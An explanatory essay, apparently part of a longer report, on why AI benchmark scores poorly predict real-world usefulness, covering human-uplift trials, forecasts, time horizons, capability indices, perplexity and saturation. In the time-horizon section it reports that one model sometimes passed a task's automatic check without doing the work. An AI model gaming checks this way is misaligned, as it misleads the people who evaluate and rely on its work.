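| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Performance fell partly because people didn't tell the models enough. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out important information, and the person supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants were also hardly better than chance at picking out the correct conditions from the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.21 per conversation and were correct about a third of the time. Command R+ did worst of the models alone and best in conversation, but this reversal may be luck, because the conversation figures have margins of error of about six points.

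The marking may explain part of the drop from 94.9%. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours long answers. Participants using a model listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The marking can't explain why they did worse than people without a model, since the same rule applied to both groups.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the result. They took 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient worked little better. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they had trouble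 with different scenarios than people did. With only ten scenarios per model, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but neither test could have been used to forecast how the public would do.

The participants weren't ill, and all three models date from 2024. The study is good evidence that a high exam score did not make those models useful to the public, but it doesn't show how today's models would do.

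*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial with newer models. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

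The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the models' effect on this outcome is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so if the true rate without models is 6.6%, the rate with them could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

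They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks, which they had not planned to do. They estimated that access to models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This result is compatible with a slight hindrance, no effect or a doubling, but makes a fivefold improvement very unlikely.

The researchers had chosen these models for doing well on biology benchmarks. Experts write the questions for such benchmarks in technical language and include the information a model needs to answer them. A novice may not know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

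### Time

Benchmarks usually measure how often a model succeeds, but an employer may care more about how long the work takes. A model that often succeeds can still waste time if people have to write instructions, wait, and check the result.

Suppose a bug takes a programmer 60 minutes to fix by hand. Trying the AI first takes 20 minutes, including the check, and if its fix is no good, the programmer starts again from nothing. If the AI succeeds with probability $p$, the average time in minutes is

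$$20 + 60(1-p)$$

The AI saves time only if the success rate $p$ is above 20/60, or one in three. At 50%, the average time is 50 minutes, 17% less than without AI. But if 50% of fixes pass the tests and only half of those are acceptable, the average is 65 minutes, 8% more than without AI.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI, even though they were free to ignore it. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

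The leading models of the time could complete 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR, which also ran this trial, says the low acceptance rates in its later study make the slowdown slightly less surprising. But nobody measured how often the models' fixes were acceptable on the programmers' own tasks, so the invented arithmetic illustrates only one possible explanation. The programmers also knew their very large projects extremely well, and someone new to a project might have gained time.

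METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten programmers from the first trial and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In the table, a minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast for the first trial | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
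| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result, early 2025 | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |
| Measured result, returning programmers, from August 2025 | −18% (interval −38% to +9%) |
| Measured result, new programmers, from August 2025 | −4% (interval −15% to +9%) |

AI slowed down the programmers in the first trial, but they still believed afterwards that it had saved them time. Surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them are therefore a poor substitute for timing the work.

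The later results suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the results probably understate the saving, because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing. Some programmers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept certain tasks out of the trial. One said he avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Time measurements also became unreliable for programmers who ran several AI agents at once or did other work while they waited.

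An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to account for the missing people and tasks. It estimated a speedup of about 20%, under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour large gains. There is reasonable evidence that late-2025 tools no longer slowed developers down, but no reliable figure for how much time they saved.

### Single pieces of work and whole projects

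Tests of paid work can also give very different impressions depending on how much of a job each item covers, as two from autumn 2025 show. In OpenAI's GDPval, a model produces a single piece of professional work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, from supplied instructions and files. Experts from the same occupation then compare the result with a human professional's version, without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses whole freelance projects, including animations, architectural designs and games. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work in place of the freelancer's.

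At launch, the best model on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. The best system on the Remote Labor Index, an agent called Manus, produced acceptable work for 2.5% of projects. Both results are about a year old and shouldn't be used to judge current models. But the systems were from the same period, and a reader who saw only the GDPval result would have thought AI could do much more paid work than a reader who saw only the Remote Labor Index result.

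The two figures can both be right. Freelance projects take longer and often involve video, sound or three-dimensional models, which language models handle less well than text. Longer projects also offer more chances to fail. If a project has ten parts and one bad part is enough for the client to reject the whole, a model that gets each part right 70% of the time will complete only about 3% of such projects, assuming its errors are independent. The client also needs a usable result, whereas an expert comparing two reports can prefer one even if both are poor.

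Neither test measures what happens when the work is used. GDPval's experts don't have to act on the report, and nobody pays for the model's animation. Both tests are closer to measuring real outcomes than exam questions are, but someone deciding how many staff to hire would still need to know how long people spend explaining the work and correcting the results. GDPval-AA is even less useful for that decision because it only ranks models against each other.

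*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes 28 cases in which AI systems did well on tests and badly in use. Two of the causes it identifies hardly appear in the trials above. One is that help from AI can leave people less able to do the work later. Someone who finishes a programming exercise with AI may learn less from it, and a test of the finished program wouldn't show this. The other is that a good average can hide bad results for some groups or places. A hospital system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed 67% of cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients, despite good results in its developer's checks. The cases cover several kinds of AI, and the sepsis system was not a language model. Because the paper collects only failures, it also can't show how often test scores mislead people.

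### Whether better use or newer models would close the gaps

One objection to these studies is that people used the models badly. Researchers call getting a model to perform at its best "elicitation", which includes writing better instructions, supplying better tools and training users. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the code quality problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable fixes. In the laboratory trial, participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

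The objection is strongest for software, because a company can write its conventions into the instructions once and use them for every fix. It is weaker for public use. People won't take a course before asking a model about a headache, so a study of public use should include how untrained people use the model. Practice may not be enough to improve results. In the laboratory trial, participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. This evidence is weak, because people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

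The models were also old, which is a good reason not to apply the exact figures to current models. But newer models narrow the gap only if their results in use improve faster than their test scores. Among the models in METR's review, acceptance rates rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR looked only at models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points with a standard error of 12, so the evidence doesn't show whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

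The trials of programmers are more encouraging for newer models. AI slowed the returning programmers down at first, but within about a year it was probably speeding them up. Their tools had improved and they had more practice, and the trial can't separate the two effects. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether the public would benefit.

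Scores can also make a model look less useful than it is. In METR's review, maintainers looked at 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that for one issue a valid fix had failed. A fix that a maintainer rejects may still save a programmer time if it only needs tidying, but a test that counts only finished work doesn't measure this.

The outcomes chosen for a trial can hide benefits in the same way. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of people with models than without reached 21 of them. People with models also succeeded at growing cells more often (69% versus 55%) and about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates could still be chance (P = 0.059), and the 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed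 the earlier ones. Still, looking only at the 5.2% and 6.6% would miss signs that the models helped people get started.

### Forecasts as a substitute for outcomes

Some outcomes are too rare, slow or dangerous to measure in a trial. Researchers can instead ask experts and good forecasters what they expect to happen if AI reaches a certain score. The laboratory trial can be used to check how well this works, because 77 people forecast its result before it was known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the three central tasks.

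| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate and the virologists' were the least, perhaps because virologists have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small and this is a single trial, so it doesn't show that forecasting skill generally leads to better predictions than knowledge of the subject. But all three groups expected the models to help, and all three overestimated how many novices would succeed.

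In an earlier study, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

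Some of the rise in estimated risk from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect abilities other than those the benchmark measures. An expert who expects AI to reach a score in 2030, and is asked to imagine that it does so by early 2026, has to imagine faster progress in general and may assume that other abilities would come with the score. A model might reach the score without those abilities, so reaching it doesn't establish that the risk is now 1.5%.

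The laboratory trial gives a further reason for caution, because o3 was one of the models the novices could use. When 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked for estimates if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, and the median was 0.7%. Oddly, this hypothetical fivefold gain in a laboratory raised the estimate less than a test score did in the earlier study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different forecasters and definitions of an outbreak, but it suggests that the earlier experts read a great deal into the test.

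Nobody will soon be able to check the 1.5% forecast against what happens. If the true risk is 1.5% a year, there is an 86% chance of ten years without such an epidemic. If it is 0.3%, the chance is 97%. A decade without one would therefore hardly help to choose between the two figures. A government can learn from forecasts like these what informed people believe and which experiments would change their minds, but the forecasts are no substitute for evidence that the score and the risk are connected.

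Forecasts of test scores are much easier to check. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity and about nearer-term events, including how AI would do on several benchmarks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the actual results on the four AI benchmarks.

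| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The 2.3% forecast on the Olympiad question has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor forecasting than one. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. They weren't independent, because the same advances in AI helped with all of them, but the implied chance of all four could still be no higher than the 2.3% for the Olympiad question alone.

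Despite their low figures, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts over all 38 questions, and both groups were too optimistic about clean energy technology. Individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting no change or a continuation of the existing trend. Those who were accurate on these questions shared no consistent view of the dangers of the next century, so their record is little help in deciding whose estimate of a long-term risk to trust.

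The 2022 forecasters underestimated AI's benchmark scores, while those who forecast the laboratory trial and the first programming trial overestimated how much AI would help the people using it. These were mostly different people answering different questions, and there were only two trials. Still, having underestimated past benchmark scores is a reason to raise forecasts of future scores, but not to raise forecasts of what people will achieve with AI by the same amount.

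## Scales that express scores in hours, linked points or prediction loss

A score of 80% on one coding test can't be compared with 80% on another, and neither score shows what work the model can do. To express performance in other units, METR has tried hours of human labour, the research institute Epoch AI has tried points on a scale that links many benchmarks, and OpenAI has tried a measure of how well the model predicts text.

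### Item mapping and the logistic curve

School test scores were hard to interpret long before AI benchmark scores were. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests pupils in the United States, reports mathematics scores on a scale from 0 to 500, and few parents know what 280 means. NAEP therefore publishes item maps, which place each question at the score where pupils are likely to answer it correctly, so parents can see what kinds of problem pupils at 280 usually solve. NAEP defines "likely" as a 65% chance for questions with written answers and 74% for multiple-choice questions with four options, where pupils can guess. PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, uses 62%.

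The cut-offs are conventions. If NAEP required 80% instead of 65%, every written question would move up the scale, although no pupil's ability would have changed.

Item maps rely on a curve that relates ability to the chance of success. In a simple version, a pupil with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}} \qquad\text{or, rearranged,}\qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = a(\theta-b)$$

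This is the logistic curve, shaped like a flattened S. A pupil whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the slope $a$ sets how quickly that chance rises with ability. The logit, $\log(p/(1-p))$, is the logarithm of the odds. On the logit scale the curve becomes a straight line, so equal gains in ability produce equal gains in logits but not in percentage points. Going from 50% to 60% takes 0.41 logits, while going from 89% to 99% takes 2.5, about six times as much.

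### Time horizons

Applying this curve to AI requires a difficulty rating for each task. METR rates difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure based on this, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The 50% time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which the fitted curve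 crosses 50%. For a task that takes a person time $t$, the curve can be written as

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the slope.

In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two figures determine the whole curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so $4 = (289/27)^{\beta}$, which gives $\beta \approx 0.585$. For an eight-hour task, the odds are $(289/480)^{0.585} \approx 0.74$, and the chance of success is 0.74/1.74, or about 43%.

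| Time a skilled person needs | Chance of success implied for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The model can therefore still complete some tasks longer than its horizon, since each doubling of task length cuts its odds of success by only a third. But it would also fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks, which someone who hears "nearly five hours" may expect to be safe. Extending the same curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but that number shouldn't be taken seriously. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result, so METR doesn't publish one.

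METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours. With the slope held fixed, the 43% would range from about 30% to 64% across that interval.

The curve gives only an average, like a benchmark score. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

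A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

### Which tasks the hours refer to

METR's tasks are self-contained, can be checked by a program, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result instead of a program running automatic checks. The human times come from people new to the problem, so METR advises comparing them with what a new hire or a freelancer could do. A programmer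 who knows the project may need far less time.

A model's measured time horizon depends on the tasks in the test suite. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised suite with 228 tasks instead of 170. The models had not changed, but GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320, and that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes this mostly to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

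The suite is weakest on long tasks. Only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR has since added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR's June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how unreliable the unit can be in that region. The model sometimes cheated by passing a task's automatic check without doing the work. METR obtained a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted those runs as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it handled them a third way. It warned that the figures were not robust.

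Much of the spread between 11 and 270 hours comes from the unit. If Sol's curve had the same slope as Claude Opus 4.5's, the three horizons would imply success rates of about 55%, 78% and 89% on eight-hour tasks. These rates are still very different, but the 34-point gap becomes a 24-fold gap in hours because the curve is shallow and crosses 50% beyond nearly all the tasks that METR had. It therefore helps to check a model's success rates on the longest tasks it attempted before quoting a very long horizon.

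METR updated the suite again in November 2026, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. The models did worse on work that called for judgment. METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations the models designed useful, and models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks address the shortage of tasks at the top of the scale, but these results suggest that a single number of hours won't cover both coding and judgment.

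Records from inside AI companies allow a rough comparison of benchmark results with ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to estimate that their models complete 80% of real research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Extending METR's chart to current models gives task lengths at the same success rate that are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

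Part of this gap reflects a difference in expertise. Naam notes that METR's researchers expected an expert in a particular field might be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people they timed. Even the full factor of ten would leave a gap of three or four times. Naam also compares an extrapolation with observational data, on tasks that staff chose to hand over. This comparison is good evidence against reading METR's hours as hours of an employee's work, but much weaker evidence for any particular conversion rate.

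In July 2026, METR (2026) identified two further weaknesses of the time horizon. Pass-or-fail scoring discards information when results vary in quality, and the method doesn't fully specify how much the agent or the human may spend. METR proposes an alternative called the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget in dollars at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

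METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR re-ran the final versions of their code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. Dollars are easier to use than hours for a company deciding what to pay for. But the method only works when improvement can be measured by degrees, which usually rules out bug fixes, and there is no horizon once an agent is better value at every budget.

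### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR measures difficulty by timing people, which is expensive. Epoch AI instead infers difficulty from the models' scores. Its Capabilities Index applies the logistic curve to whole benchmarks, so that the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ is its slope. Epoch observes only the scores and chooses the values of the other quantities that fit them best. Two models don't have to be run on the same set of benchmarks. If one was run on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and the other on the medium one and a hard one, the shared benchmark connects them. This lets Epoch put models from 2023 and 2026 on one chart, even though few benchmarks can distinguish the models within both groups.

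The formula contains only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. Doubling every difference and halving every slope would also leave the predictions unchanged. The zero and the size of a point are therefore arbitrary, and Epoch set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Calling GPT-5 "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes no sense, just as 30°C is not twice as hot as 15°C.

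A difference in points predicts a difference in scores, but the size of the score difference depends on the benchmark. The table uses two invented benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 140.

| Model's index | Score on a benchmark with slope 0.10 | Score on a benchmark with slope 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 50% |
| 150 | 73% | 62% |
| 160 | 88% | 73% |
| 170 | 95% | 82% |

A ten-point lead corresponds to a difference of 23 percentage points at one place in this table and seven at another. Readers can't know the difficulty or slope for their own work until somebody measures how several models do on it. A company that had recorded acceptance rates for a dozen models could fit the same kind of curve to them and predict a new model's acceptance rate from its index. Without such records, a ten-point lead means only that the model will probably score higher on the sort of benchmark that Epoch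 included.

The index is also less exact than its two decimal places suggest. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro 153.99 points, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so a model two points ahead might not be better. Because the index summarises every benchmark in one number, a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at using a computer can get the same score as one with the opposite strengths.

Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At the recent pace of roughly 15 points a year, the horizon would double three times a year, or every four months, which is about the pace METR's own chart has shown. This agreement supports the arithmetic but is little evidence about real-world work, since both scales rest on benchmark results.

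The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has instead linked the index to a real-world outcome, revenue. It observed that AI revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so the same data could be described as tenfold growth per year. Over those years companies also hired sales staff, cut prices, released new products and became better known, and any of these could have raised revenue without a more capable model.

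Comparing the revenue of models on sale in the same month would remove the effect of time, though the comparison would also need to adjust for price and existing customers. Until someone does this, the tenfold figure shouldn't be used to predict what a company would earn from a model 15 points better than its current one.

### Log-perplexity

OpenAI's proposal does without tasks altogether. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Researchers can give it a document that it hasn't seen and check what probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the $i$-th token, then

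$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

Prediction loss, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average log score with the sign reversed, so lower is better. The average log score is what determined how fast Ana's money grew. Unlike most benchmark answers, the model's forecasts are probabilities that researchers can compare with what followed. But the model is forecasting the next token, which nobody deciding whether to use a model cares about directly.

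In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI developers use log-perplexity to compare models and set shared safety limits. He also released OpenAI's figures, measured on internal code that the company had kept out of training. The third column below converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

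| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki attaches to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | 45% or more | "Transformative" work in cybersecurity and mathematics |

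Pachocki argues that training a model to predict text creates most of its abilities, while later training and better instructions draw them out. Benchmarks suited to GPT-3 were of little use by GPT-4, but the same loss measurement still works. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* recounts his main example. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for over a year, and after it switched to a model at about 0.76 on that measure, it began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another.

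But OpenAI attached the abilities to the values afterwards. Pachocki says it was "not at all clear a priori" that they would appear where they did. Any list of growing abilities would fit a falling number, and the same list would fit the date or the size of the computers equally well. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. Almost any impressive result would satisfy that forecast. If OpenAI named an ability, a test for it and a range of values before training the next model, the result would be much more informative.

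A bigger problem is that log-perplexity leaves out everything developers do after the initial training on text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values on OpenAI's chart, despite being released almost three years apart. In the same period, METR's horizon for OpenAI's models rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. Most of that improvement came from training models to reason at length, which doesn't lower perplexity, so a shared limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of it. Pachocki acknowledges the omission and proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the objection applies only to using perplexity alone.

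Comparing models from different developers is harder still, because the score depends on how each developer's tokeniser splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. The log-perplexity is 0.90 if the model's tokeniser splits the file into 1,000 tokens, but 1.00 if it splits the file into 900 longer ones. This difference doesn't reflect ability, yet it is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the effect of the tokeniser.

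The choice of text has no similarly simple fix. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 546 separate domains of English and code because a single average can hide how differently a model fits each one. OpenAI's code may resemble its own models' training data more than it resembles a competitor's. Other developers also can't run their models on that code unless OpenAI shares it. For now, the figures are best used to compare OpenAI's models with each other.

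Even on a scale of prediction loss, equal steps may not be equally important. Some of what comes next in a file is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows its value. The fall from 0.99 to 0.8 on OpenAI's data would have removed 39% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.5, and 66% if it were 0.7. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki as expecting that, near the floor, "smaller gains on perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in model intelligence".

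### Whether a steeper line means faster progress

Cotra and Denain (2026) published METR's analysis of the 13 models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, two days after OpenAI released its data. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

The slower rate, 0.022 a year, is an average over a very uneven period. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at that rate, but they were released at most a little over a year apart. The rest of the period was nearly flat except for GPT-4.5. METR's factor of seven therefore partly reflects a comparison between 2026 and an unusually long plateau, and it would be smaller if 2026 were compared with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

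A change of tokeniser could have exaggerated the plateau. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens were longer and OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse than they were. But this wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokeniser changed again. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

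If the fall is real, it may not start a lasting trend. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its initial training for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together, beginning with a model in about March 2026. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, crediting mainly long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly the automation of research by AI. Over nine months, the release of delayed improvements would look much the same as a permanent speed-up, so later models will be needed to tell them apart.

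Other scales show the acceleration at different dates. Epoch AI finds that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. OpenAI's log-perplexity was almost flat at the time. Epoch AI also tested an index built from WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, and found no acceleration. These results are compatible because the reasoning models that arrived in 2024 raised scores on tasks where a model can work at length, while the improvements of 2026 include better prediction of text.

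The comparison does show how much a claim about speed depends on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none of the available scales has equal steps like those on a thermometer, so none can establish whether AI is improving faster in any general sense. For example, a time horizon doubles when it goes from one minute to two and when it goes from four hours to eight, but the second increase adds 240 times as many minutes. The same data can therefore look like steady progress on a chart of doublings and sharp acceleration on a chart of hours. Which chart is more useful to an employer depends on how much of the firm's work consists of tasks of each length, and neither METR's curve nor the other two scales include that information.

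## What saturation does to a scale

METR warns that its time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. As models improve, most benchmarks eventually have the same problem, because hardly any of their items are still too hard. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that the strongest models get nearly the same score and it no longer separates them.

Saturation can occur well below 100%. If five leading models all score about 79%, a buyer learns as little about which is best as if they had all scored 99%. Saturation also depends on which models are compared, as Ulurmak and Kurban point out in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). A test that can't rank this year's leaders may still rank small models that run on a phone.

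### An index of saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. They took the top five scores on each leaderboard and divided the gap between first and fifth by the gap's standard error:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad \text{saturation index} = e^{-R^2}$$

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation, and near 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above.

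MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, shows how the index works. OpenAI's o3 came first with 99.2%, and Claude Opus 4 came fifth with 98.2%. The index treats a test of $n$ items as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, so the 500 problems count as about 22:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.992 \times 0.008 + 0.982 \times 0.018}{\sqrt{500}}} \approx 0.034$$

The one-point gap is therefore 0.30 standard errors, and the index is 0.92.

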